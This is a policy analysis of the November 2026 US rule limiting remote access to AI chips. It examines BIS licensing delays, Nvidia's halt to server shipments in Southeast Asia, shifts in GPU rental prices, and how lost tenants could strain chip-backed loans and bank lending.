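BIS has about 500 employees, according to Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 licence applications of all kinds in an average of 38 days. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites industry data showing that chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, which included a temporary halt to all licensing. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives an average of 62 days for all licences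 in 2025. Warren is a Democratic critic of the administration, but the industry data also suggest that processing has slowed.

Long delays can build up when BIS receives slightly more applications than it can decide. If it can decide 38,000 cases a year and receives 5% more, its backlog grows by 1,900 cases each year, adding about 18 days to the wait. New chip rules contribute to these delays. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) cites industry officials who said that applications under earlier chip controls had worsened a shortage of licensing officers.

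More money would help, but perhaps not quickly. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources. Other departments also review many applications, so hiring at BIS alone might not remove the delay. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found that US technology exporters were waiting longer and learning less about the status of their applications, though it also describes rigorous review of sensitive exports as necessary.

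A government can also design a rule that needs fewer decisions. A higher threshold or approval in advance would reduce applications. Accredited private auditors could do some of the checking, though no accreditation system exists yet. Reporting requires fewer decisions than licensing, but staff still have to read the reports. FinCEN, the US agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, had a 2024 budget allocation of $229 million, including funding for 350 staff.

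Under the 90-day deadline for existing services, a provider whose application takes 76 days to process has only two weeks to prepare it. An application involving a Chinese tenant will probably take longer than one for a Canadian buyer. BIS could remove much of the risk of interruption by letting providers that apply on time continue their existing services until it decides. A slow decision would then prolong a Chinese customer's access instead of emptying part of a data centre, and the government would have a stronger reason to hire licensing officers.

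## What happened to chips, prices and projects after the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. Within ten days Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators in Asia were offering American companies capacity they had planned to rent to Chinese companies. Some capacity in the region is therefore without customers, at least for now. Chip users elsewhere have not had to pay more. Rents for Nvidia's newest chips fell, but they began falling before the announcement, and the rule is only one of several possible causes.

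### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

On 26 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship.

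Much of this was compliance, because shipments to non-US buyers in these countries had needed a licence since 19 November and hardly any supplier could have obtained one within a week. Brazil is subject to the same licence requirement but was not among the countries in the report, perhaps because there were few orders to stop there. Nvidia also had another reason to be careful in Southeast Asia. On 24 November, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that the US and Singaporean governments are investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

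Even a Malaysian neocloud that serves only Malaysian companies cannot get its servers. Critics had predicted this kind of harm to permitted users, but they expected slow licensing to cause it. Deliveries stopped before any licensing delays at BIS could have taken effect.

The cost depends on how long the halt lasts, which was unclear when the news broke. A few days later, an industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) described it as temporary. An operator loses a month's rent if it waits a month for a licence, but if BIS refuses the licence, the operator has no chips to put in its building.

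### Malaysia's exposure and the projects in doubt

Investors in Malaysia reacted within a day of the announcement. At their lowest point during trading on 17 November, shares in MN Holdings were down 19.35% and those in Critical Holdings were down 19.51%, according to figures from The Edge Malaysia in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Both companies are engineering contractors that work on data centres, so the falls probably reflect fears about future construction more than about rents. Of the market movements in November, this is the easiest to attribute to the rule, because it followed so quickly and affected companies that depend on building in Malaysia.

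Malaysia had a lot at stake. Mustaffa, citing the country's investment minister, reports that it has 117 data centres with a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), which made up 35.2% of all approved investment.

Nobody publishes how much of Southeast Asia's data centre capacity depends on Chinese customers. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) estimated the share for the investment bank Natixis from known owners and tenants. By this estimate, 32% of the capacity operating in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is more than 45%.

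These shares are larger than the capacity the rule restricts, because they include sites with Chinese owners and some Chinese tenants that use less than the threshold or run recommender systems, which the end-use control exempts. Mustaffa's industry sources pointed out that Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping services. But suppliers still need a licence to ship chips to the region for exempt uses. Yicai Global reports that Thailand approved a THB842 billion ($24.8 billion) project this year to add servers for ByteDance's TikTok. A supplier would need a licence to send advanced AI chips there even if the servers only recommended videos.

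The evidence from Johor so far consists of warnings. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had stopped rushing into the market and begun examining its risks. "Capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective," Tan said. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

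That is one anonymous person's guess, and it is higher than Garcia Herrero's base estimate of the China-linked share of existing capacity. It could still be right if planned projects rely more on Chinese customers than existing ones do. The former manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, to lock in the price. They expected the profit from these deals to outweigh the penalty for not using the power.

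The planned megawatts of cancelled projects may overstate the damage, because an operator that gives up an electricity reservation pays a penalty but does not leave an empty building behind. Finished data halls without tenants and cancelled server orders measure stranded capacity better than the size of abandoned plans.

### Asian operators look for American customers

On 25 November, Bloomberg reported that data centres across Asia were trying to sell spare computing power to US buyers (*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, The Business Times, 2026). The story relies on Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity and tracks more than 200 data centre companies. Jain said that Asia-Pacific neoclouds that sell to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were "trying to broker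 it into the US". *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were also approaching buyers in Western Europe.

Jain named no sellers or buyers, and a company building an exchange benefits from publicity about spare capacity. The account is still plausible, because it describes what one would expect a provider with a large Chinese customer to do.

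The surplus appeared before the rule required any existing service to stop. Existing services to Chinese companies can continue without a licence until 17 February 2027, while new ones above the threshold need one immediately. The capacity on offer in November therefore probably came mostly from contracts that had not yet started, or from operators acting before the deadline. Unless BIS approves many licences, more capacity could reach the market as the deadline approaches, some of it possibly from outside Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero writes that companies are already reviewing deals in Japan and that the rule could cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

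By the end of November, Southeast Asia had both capacity that operators could not rent out as planned and servers that they had ordered but could not receive. Both count as stranded. Two and a half weeks is too short to know whether the capacity will stay unused, and operators' efforts to find American customers suggest that they expect to rent out at least some of it.

The timing fits the view that notice periods matter. Deliveries had almost no grace period and stopped within about a week. Existing services have a 90-day grace period, and their operators have been able to look for new customers while the old ones still pay.

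### Rents before and after the rule

Several companies track the rental price of Nvidia's chips, and they disagree about the level and the direction. The data firm Ornn bases its prices on completed rentals. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives Ornn's late November prices and how far each chip's price had fallen from its peak. The peaks in the table are calculated from those figures. Liquid Compute has an index for the B300, Nvidia's more powerful successor to the B200. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives "implied" prices for the week to 28 November without naming the index.

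| Index | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | B200 | $9.95 (peak, 8 November) | $9.07 (late November) | −8.8% |
| Ornn | H200 | $7.77 (peak, 11 November) | $6.53 (23 November) | −16% |
| Ornn | B300 | $14.30 (peak, mid-October) | $10.87 (late November) | −24% |
| Liquid Compute | B300 | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (24 November) | −7% |
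| Not named | B200 | $9.09 (21 November) | $9.52 (28 November) | +4.7% |
| Not named | B300 | $11.51 (21 November) | $10.85 (28 November) | −5.7% |
| Not named | H200 | $6.00 (21 November) | $6.88 (28 November) | +14.7% |
| Not named | H100 | $2.89 (21 November) | $2.95 (28 November) | +2.1% |

Ornn's late November price for the B300 is about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's, probably because the two count different kinds of contract. But both show its price falling, as does the unnamed index. The evidence for the other chips is mixed. B200 rents fell for two weeks in November and then seem to have partly recovered.

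Even after falling, rents in late November were higher than a few months earlier. On 7 September, Ornn's hourly prices were $6.75 for the B200 and $4.56 for the H200, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By late November, the B200 cost 34% more and the H200 cost 43% more. Another data firm, Silicon Data, found that the B200's spot price was 28% higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

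Rents on long contracts may have fallen more sharply. In late November the technology news site The Information reported that rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips on multi-year contracts had dropped by 30–40% within a few weeks, according to a summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The same summary reports a smaller drop for Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, who had just rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average.

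In Silicon Data's figures, by contrast, the price of 24-month contracts for the B200 rose 14% between May and November. The two sets of figures are compatible if contract prices rose steeply during the summer and fell only in late November, because a monthly average would still include the high prices from earlier in November.

Most of these price swings are no larger than their index's usual movements, so they don't count as signs of destabilisation. Ornn's H100 price rose by 22% in the month to 7 September without any new rule, and the H200 gained almost 15% in one week on the unnamed index. Falls of 9% and 16% over about two weeks are therefore unremarkable. The B300's 24% fall is larger but started a month before the announcement. Only the reported 30–40% drop in long contracts stands out, and it applies only to some chips and contracts.

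### Unsold servers and long delivery times

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" after years in which the industry assumed that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable. According to 财联社, the report attributes a short-term surplus of chips in the United States to the new export rule, and weaker demand from AI companies to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres.

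Building delays can explain unsold servers but not falling rents. When servers go unsold for lack of finished buildings, fewer chips reach the rental market, so rents should rise. Expensive loans can also leave servers unsold, because neoclouds borrow to buy them. Rents fall only if more working chips reach the market or demand from renters falls. Asian operators are one possible source of extra chips, since their chips are already installed or have buildings waiting.

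Delivery times, however, do not fit with a glut. Stan cites a report in Taiwan's China Times that new orders for B300 servers were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, compared with the 8 to 16 weeks that Burch and Margulies found in June. Sellers can have unsold servers while factories are still filling orders from months earlier, but if the surplus lasts, delivery times should shorten during 2027.

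Chips became extremely expensive inside China. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so each would cost about $425,000, roughly six times the price per chip of the B200 cluster that ByteDance planned in Malaysia. An effective restriction would produce this pattern of higher prices in China and lower ones outside it.

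### Other events that affected rents

Some companies could have prepared for the rule before BIS announced it. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that Washington was considering limits on remote access. But expectations of a rule do not easily explain why rents rose through September and peaked at different times for different chips.

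| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | News that the US government is considering limits on remote access | Wang |
| Mid-October | B300 rents peak | SpaceX资讯 |
| 8 and 11 November | B200 rents peak, then H200 rents | SpaceX资讯 |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | The Business Times |
| 16 November | BIS announces the rule | EconoTimes |
| 17 November | Malaysian data centre shares fall | EconoTimes |
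| 19 November | The rule takes effect | EconoTimes |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | The Business Times |
| 24 November | The US government blacklists Megaspeed and related companies | Mustaffa |
| 25 November | News that SpaceX has cut rents and that Anthropic will return chips | SpaceX资讯 |
| 26 November | News that Nvidia has halted shipments to four countries | The Straits Times |

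SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out its chips, had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. That was roughly what it charged large customers, so the premium small customers had paid because chips were scarce had almost disappeared.

SpaceX had its own incentive to cut prices and fill its existing capacity soon, because it rents mostly on short contracts and will install many of Nvidia's next chips in 2027. It may also have been responding to cheaper offers from Asia. Its cuts could have helped cause the wider fall in rents or resulted from it, and the dates don't show which.

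Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, confirmed that prices had fallen for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer, but said they were rising for some large, tightly connected clusters. The company's average price was also rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in describing demand as strong, but if his account is right, the market had no general surplus, and large clusters that had trained Chinese models had not yet become available to other customers, though the February deadline could change that.

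SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was already offering these chips from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price for the H200 at the time. This cast doubt on Musk's earlier statement that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity (IT之家, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商*, 2026).

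The H200s are a small part of Anthropic's business with SpaceX. At $5 an hour each, they would earn about $180 million a month, while Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December. But Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice after early 2027, so the news may have made other buyers expect much more capacity to return to the market, for reasons unrelated to Chinese tenants.

Demand may have weakened too. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that spending on AI models grew by 8% in November, after growing by 40% in October. Use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), rose by 79%, but the average price fell by 39%. Developers that earn less per token may be less willing to pay record rents, even if they need more chips.

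Huang's resignation is harder to connect with lower rents. Doubts about Nvidia's guarantees to neoclouds could make lenders more cautious, but fewer loans would eventually mean fewer chips for rent and higher prices. The resignation is more relevant to the shipment halt. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, notes that news of the halt came the same week as Huang's return. A company whose chief executive had just come back from a scandal connected with Megaspeed would want to avoid further suspicion of diversion.

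Nvidia also sets its own limit on Chinese tenants, and some of its resellers set a stricter one. An operator might therefore drop a Chinese customer that the rule allows it to keep, just to be sure of its next delivery. The rule would be partly responsible for the loss, since sellers fear penalties, but a licence from BIS would not necessarily reverse it.

### Whether the rule could have moved rents this much

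The rule could affect roughly 690,000 H100 equivalents, or almost 8% of the 9 million that King considers rentable worldwide. This estimate combines ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1.03 million H100 equivalents with data cited by Garcia Herrero that two-thirds of the compute Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia.

In the simple rental market described earlier, owners had to lower rents by 10% to replace customers that had used 10% of the chips. By the same reasoning, releasing all the Chinese-rented capacity in Southeast Asia would lower rents by about 8%. Operators had probably released much less capacity by the end of November, because most existing services could continue.

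The rule could have had a larger effect on particular chips. Chinese companies want Nvidia's newest chips for training, so they may have rented a much higher share of B300s than of older chips. That would help explain why the B300's price fell most clearly. Other customers may also respond less to lower prices than the simple example assumes, at least in the first weeks, when they have no new projects ready to use the chips.

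On these figures, the rule could plausibly explain much of the 7% fall in Liquid Compute's index, but not a general fall of 30–40%. It may explain less of even the 7% fall, because B300 rents peaked early. Jain told Bloomberg that B300 prices were already falling in October, before BIS had announced anything.

### How one rule can hurt Asian operators and help customers elsewhere

When a Chinese tenant leaves a data centre in Johor, customers in other countries can use the computing power, but the owner bears most of the loss.

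Suppose an operator planned to rent 2,000 B300s to a Chinese developer at $7.72 an hour each, or $11.3 million a month, but instead rents 1,500 of them to American customers at $7.19. Its revenue is $7.9 million a month, 30% less than planned, and its costs are almost the same. A start-up in Texas that rents 200 of the chips saves about $77,000 a month compared with the old price.

Servers that never reached Asia have a similar effect. If a manufacturer sells them to an American cloud provider, customers there have more chips available, while the original buyer pays for an empty data hall. The extra chips take longer to become available than the hall takes to become a burden on the buyer, because the American provider needs space and power before it can install the servers.

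When rents fall, even a provider outside Asia with no Chinese customers, such as a neocloud in Texas, earns less as its contracts come up for renewal. Whether that endangers its loans is a separate question. The critics' main prediction about prices was that permitted users would have to compete for fewer chips. So far that has happened only to operators in the countries where deliveries stopped. Elsewhere, prices have moved in users' favour, which is closer to what supporters of the rule expected. Further falls in rents would be a sign of destabilisation if they were unusually large for the same index and researchers could trace them to the rule.

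### What a proper comparison would need

Comparing rents before and after 16 November would mix the rule's effect with those of SpaceX's cuts, Huang's resignation and weaker spending, which affected the whole market. A better method is to compare how rents changed over the same period in two similar groups of providers, only one of which the rule restricted. Events that affected both groups equally then cancel out.

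Suppose Malaysian neoclouds with large Chinese tenants had 95% of their chips rented out in October and 80% in March, while similar neoclouds without such tenants went from 95% to 92%. The first group lost 15 percentage points and the second lost 3, so the rule's estimated effect would be a fall of 12 points. Because both groups need a licence to import chips, the difference would reflect only the limit on remote access. To measure the effect of the import licence, researchers could compare Malaysian companies with US-owned ones in Malaysia, leaving out any with Chinese tenants.

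The share of chips rented out is a better measure of the rule's effect than the rent. If displaced chips in Johor push down rents in Texas, rents fall in both places, and comparing them would miss most of the effect. Any comparison of rents should at least use the same chip and contract length, since rents for small and large clusters seem to have moved in opposite directions in November.

The two groups also need to have been similar before the rule. Providers with Chinese tenants may own newer chips, carry more debt or rely on a single customer, and any of these could make them more vulnerable in a falling market. Several months of data from before the rule would show whether the two groups had been following similar trends. Comparing providers just above and just below the 12 million TPP threshold would reduce these differences, but Nvidia's resellers have weakened that comparison by refusing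 to supply some providers that the rule does not restrict.

Most of the necessary data is private. BIS will learn about some tenants from licence applications, and lenders see their borrowers' contracts, but neither normally publishes this information. Garcia Herrero suggests several signs outsiders can follow, including Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and whether US hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. Import figures should show fairly soon whether the shipment halt lasted more than a few weeks.

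The deadline of 17 February 2027 offers another chance to observe the rule's effect, because operators without a licence must then cut their service to Chinese companies to the threshold. A sudden rise in empty capacity would be much easier to explain than the changes in November, unless something else happens in the same week. The cuts may not happen as planned, however. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January, and Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on the two governments' talks before that date.

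## Whether a shock to some providers can spread through debt and contracts

A provider in Johor that loses its Chinese tenants still has to repay the loan on its chips. If it can't, its lenders and suppliers lose money too, and they may become less willing to finance providers elsewhere, including some that have never had a Chinese customer. By early December 2026 the remote-access rule had made banks more cautious about lending in parts of Asia, but there were no reports of a default caused by it. Credit for AI data centres had tightened before BIS announced the rule, mostly for other reasons.

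### How a chip-backed loan works

Burch and Margulies explain that a neocloud usually sets up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, to own a batch of chips and hold their rental contracts. The vehicle borrows part of the chips' cost and the neocloud pays the rest. Rent from customers first covers power, space and staff, then the loan payments. If the vehicle stops paying, the lenders can take control of it and collect the rent themselves.

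The chips protect lenders more when lenders finance a smaller share of the cost. If lenders finance 70%, the chips can lose 30% of their value before they are worth less than the loan. For the chips to keep covering the loan after that, the vehicle has to repay it at least as fast as they lose value.

The price of such a loan also depends on who the tenants are and how long they have signed for. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares three loans that CoreWeave took out in 2026. The first, for $8.5 billion, received an investment-grade rating. CoreWeave described it as non-recourse, which generally means that lenders can claim the vehicle's assets but not the rest of the company's. The second, for $3.1 billion, relied on two large customers without investment-grade ratings. It was rated junk, and its interest rate was 4.5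 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark for dollar loans.

The third loan, for $2.6 billion in August, had the same ratings as the second but carried an interest rate 5.5 percentage points above SOFR. It runs for about five years, while the customers' contracts average three. In the loan's final two years, repayment depends on CoreWeave renewing those contracts or finding other tenants. Global Data Center Hub concludes that lenders charged the extra percentage point because of this gap. That is plausible, but investors were also becoming warier of AI debt that summer, so the gap may explain only part of the increase.

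A tenant that leaves because of an export rule is a particular problem for lenders. Under a take-or-pay contract, a tenant that no longer wants its chips still owes the rent. But the provider normally has to make the chips available to earn that rent, and after 17 February 2027 it may need a licence to do so. If it can't supply them legally, whether the tenant must still pay depends on the contract's terms on changes in the law and events beyond either side's control.

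Taking over the chips may not help lenders much either. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that lets the lenders take over its 200,000-chip cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. They would need engineers who know the cluster, because about 9% of data centre GPUs fail each year. A lender that took over chips in Malaysia would also have to follow the export rules, and might need a licence to sell them.

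### A provider that loses half its tenants

Suppose a provider buys 10,000 chips for $500 million. It pays $150 million itself and borrows the other $350 million at 10%, to be repaid in five equal annual payments of about $92 million. Each chip rents for $3.50 an hour and is in use 90% of the time. Power, space and staff cost $80 million a year, however many chips are rented.

Lenders judge such a loan by its cover, which is the cash left after running costs divided by the loan payments:

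1. The chips earn 10,000 × $3.50 × 8,760 hours × 90%, or $276 million a year.
2. After $80 million of fixed costs, the provider has $196 million left.
3. Dividing $196 million by $92 million gives a cover of 2.1.

If half the rented capacity falls idle, rent drops to $138 million. That leaves $58 million after fixed costs, so cover is 0.6 and the provider is $34 million a year short. If the provider re-rents the idle half at 30% less, that half brings in $97 million, which raises total rent to $235 million and cover to 1.7.

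| Situation | Rent per year | Left after fixed costs | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers stay | $276 million | $196 million | 2.1 |
| Half the rented capacity falls idle | $138 million | $58 million | 0.6 |
| The provider rents that half again at 30% less | $235 million | $155 million | 1.7 |
| A fifth falls idle and stays idle | $221 million | $141 million | 1.5 |
| All capacity rents for 30% less | $193 million | $113 million | 1.2 |

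The provider can repay its loan more comfortably if it loses half its customers and replaces them at a discount than if it loses a fifth of them for good. Whether it can find new customers therefore matters more to lenders than how many a rule excludes. If the new customers pay 30% less, the provider can wait between seven and eight months for them before its cash for the year no longer covers its loan payments.

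The owners are less protected than the lenders. If all rents fell by 30%, the lenders would still receive every payment, but the owners would keep only about $21 million a year, too little to recover their $150 million investment over five years.

Many real neoclouds could absorb a smaller loss of revenue than the provider in the example. *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (中财网, 2026) summarises research that puts adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation at 40–60% of revenue for companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, compared with 71% in the example. If the example provider's running costs took half its revenue, its cover would start at 1.5, fall to zero with half its chips idle, and recover to only about 1.05 once it had rented those chips out again at 30% less.

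The same research estimates that delivering a project one quarter late can push its return below the cost of its funding. Buyers in Southeast Asia whose server deliveries Nvidia has stopped could therefore be in financial trouble even if they never planned to serve a Chinese customer.

### Who else could lose money

Nvidia is the supplier most exposed to its customers' debts. It has invested in neoclouds and AI developers, guaranteed some of their loans and promised to rent capacity that they can't sell. In August it announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms for platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026).

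A guarantee from Nvidia protects a lender by moving the loss to a company that can usually afford it. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its third quarter, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). But customers are most likely to need the guarantees when demand for compute is weak, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips. One of its largest guarantees, for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, is worth $105 billion, or about five months of profit at the third-quarter rate. That guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

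Other companies have similar arrangements. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an International Monetary Fund article, reviews 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies financed one another. Investors and lenders provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in return for $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a funded company got into trouble, its backers would expect less revenue, their investments would lose value, and the debt would become riskier.

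Large tenants also connect providers that otherwise have little to do with each other. The data centre operators Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero writes that their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. If ByteDance had to leave their data centres, both would be looking for new tenants at the same time and in the same places. In the United States, the equivalent risk comes from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which the rule does not restrict.

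Banks also connect providers, because many lend in several regions and limit their total lending to data centres. Crédit Agricole had reached its limit by July and was trying to sell part of a Hong Kong loan, according to 中财网's *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026). A bank in that position can't easily make a new loan in Texas until it has sold or recovered an old one in Asia. New lending could be held up this way even if no borrower defaults, because a loan the bank can't sell still counts towards its limit.

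### Credit conditions in autumn 2026

Banks were trying to reduce their exposure to AI months before the rule. In August a group led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of debt on a Google-backed data centre in Texas, leased to Anthropic, as Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*, reported. Then the Federal Reserve raised interest rates while investors were becoming more sceptical of AI debt, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*

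In October, CoreWeave had the most serious troubles of any neocloud that year. Its shares fell more than 15% on 14 October, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose above 16%, a level that normally signals distress. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that the company had about $50 billion of debt and expected to spend $35–39 billion on new equipment and buildings in 2026, on revenue of nearly $13 billion.

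Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10% of the insured amount per year, which implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. Such estimates tend to be too high, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for expected losses. CoreWeave's management said that $104 billion of contracted future revenue could cover its debts. But part of that revenue depends on CoreWeave having enough capacity and delivering the service, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026).

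Many neoclouds depend on the junk bond market, which was effectively closed ahead of the US midterm elections. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi to cover its funding until the market reopened. Such a loan is useful only if investors are willing to buy bonds again within a year.

The elections made matters worse, as Democrats did well and the new governor of Texas called for an immediate halt to data centre construction. That week, ING put about $500 million of data centre loans up for auction, according to International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026). Bids were due on 19 November, which was by coincidence the day the remote-access rule took effect. One of the loans was for a New Mexico campus in OpenAI's Stargate project, where Oracle had sent the developer a notice claiming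 that events beyond its control affected its obligations, as 中财网's *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026) reports. Société Générale was also selling data centre debt, and 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) puts the two banks' total at up to $800 million.

By about 9 November, banks and loan investors were tightening terms for AI borrowers even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, mentions higher interest margins, postponed neocloud bonds and stricter tests of borrowers' cash flow.

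Lenders can also finance a smaller share of the chips' cost, which limits how much a provider can buy. With $150 million of its own money, the provider in the example can buy $500 million of chips if lenders pay for 70%. If they pay for only 60%, it can buy $375 million, or 7,500 chips instead of 10,000. A change in lending terms can therefore reduce a provider's future supply by a quarter, even if it has never missed a payment.

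All of this happened before BIS announced the rule on 16 November. News in late August that the US government was considering limits on remote access may have worried some lenders, but interest rates, opposition to data centres and doubts about AI companies' revenue are enough to explain most of the decline.

Lending continued, and on 28 November EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reported that the two banks were looking for investors to take on part of the risk of their AI loans. Such transfers let the banks lend more, but make it harder to see who would lose money after a default. The European Central Bank was considering a review of the risks banks face from data centre lending, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026).

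### Loans that the rule has delayed

The best-documented case is Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud backed by Nvidia, Nokia and the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. In September it agreed a loan of up to $3.1 billion with Citi, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank, and it planned to reach a gigawatt of capacity within three years (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). The five banks intended to sell parts of the loan to other lenders (syndication).

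The syndication has stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Its lenders are asking whether it can legally import and use the chips in Indonesia, and what would happen if the US government delayed, refused or withdrew a licence, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026).

The rule is only one of the reasons the loan has stalled. The banks had aimed to finish the deal by the end of October, and they missed that date more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule. Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, writes that Nvidia had not signed its promise to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold capacity, and that Zankore had not approved the financial model its lenders needed. The licence requirement added a third obstacle, which the banks must clear before they resume work on the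 deal.

Zankore's planned customers are American, so its difficulties support the critics' claim that the rule affects providers without Chinese tenants. But the five-country licence applies to Indonesia, so the banks' questions result directly from the rule and aren't evidence that lenders have become nervous about providers the rule doesn't restrict.

AsiaOne describes a second case, in South Korea, which is outside the five countries. The neocloud PaleBlueDot wants to borrow about $600 million, and lenders are asking whether it needs a licence for a site intended for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Because the tenant would be Chinese, the lenders' caution is also a direct effect.

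Banks may start to require a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips, Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters. This would protect the bank, because a provider refused a licence would not have spent the loan. But the provider would still owe money for reserved power and construction, and possibly interest on earlier loans.

The delay could leave the banks with less to lend to other borrowers. If the five banks divided Zankore's loan equally, each committed $620 million and may have expected to sell most of it. While the loan remains open, it can count against each bank's limit on lending to data centres, even though Zankore has not drawn any money. Two of Reuters' sources said lenders might cancel such a loan if the borrower failed to get a licence. Cancelling Zankore's loan would hurt the company but free the banks to lend to someone else.

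Bankers told Reuters that they were not withdrawing from Asian data centres. Borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. But nearly all of that came before the rule, so it is weak evidence about lending since then.

### How Southeast Asia and the United States pay for data centres

A lost tenant causes more financial trouble in Southeast Asia than in the United States because Southeast Asian operators mostly build data centres to rent out, and they borrow from banks to do so. In the United States, hyperscalers built much of the capacity for themselves and can pay for it from their other businesses.

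| | Southeast Asia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of running capacity that is self-built (June 2026) | 16% | 48% |
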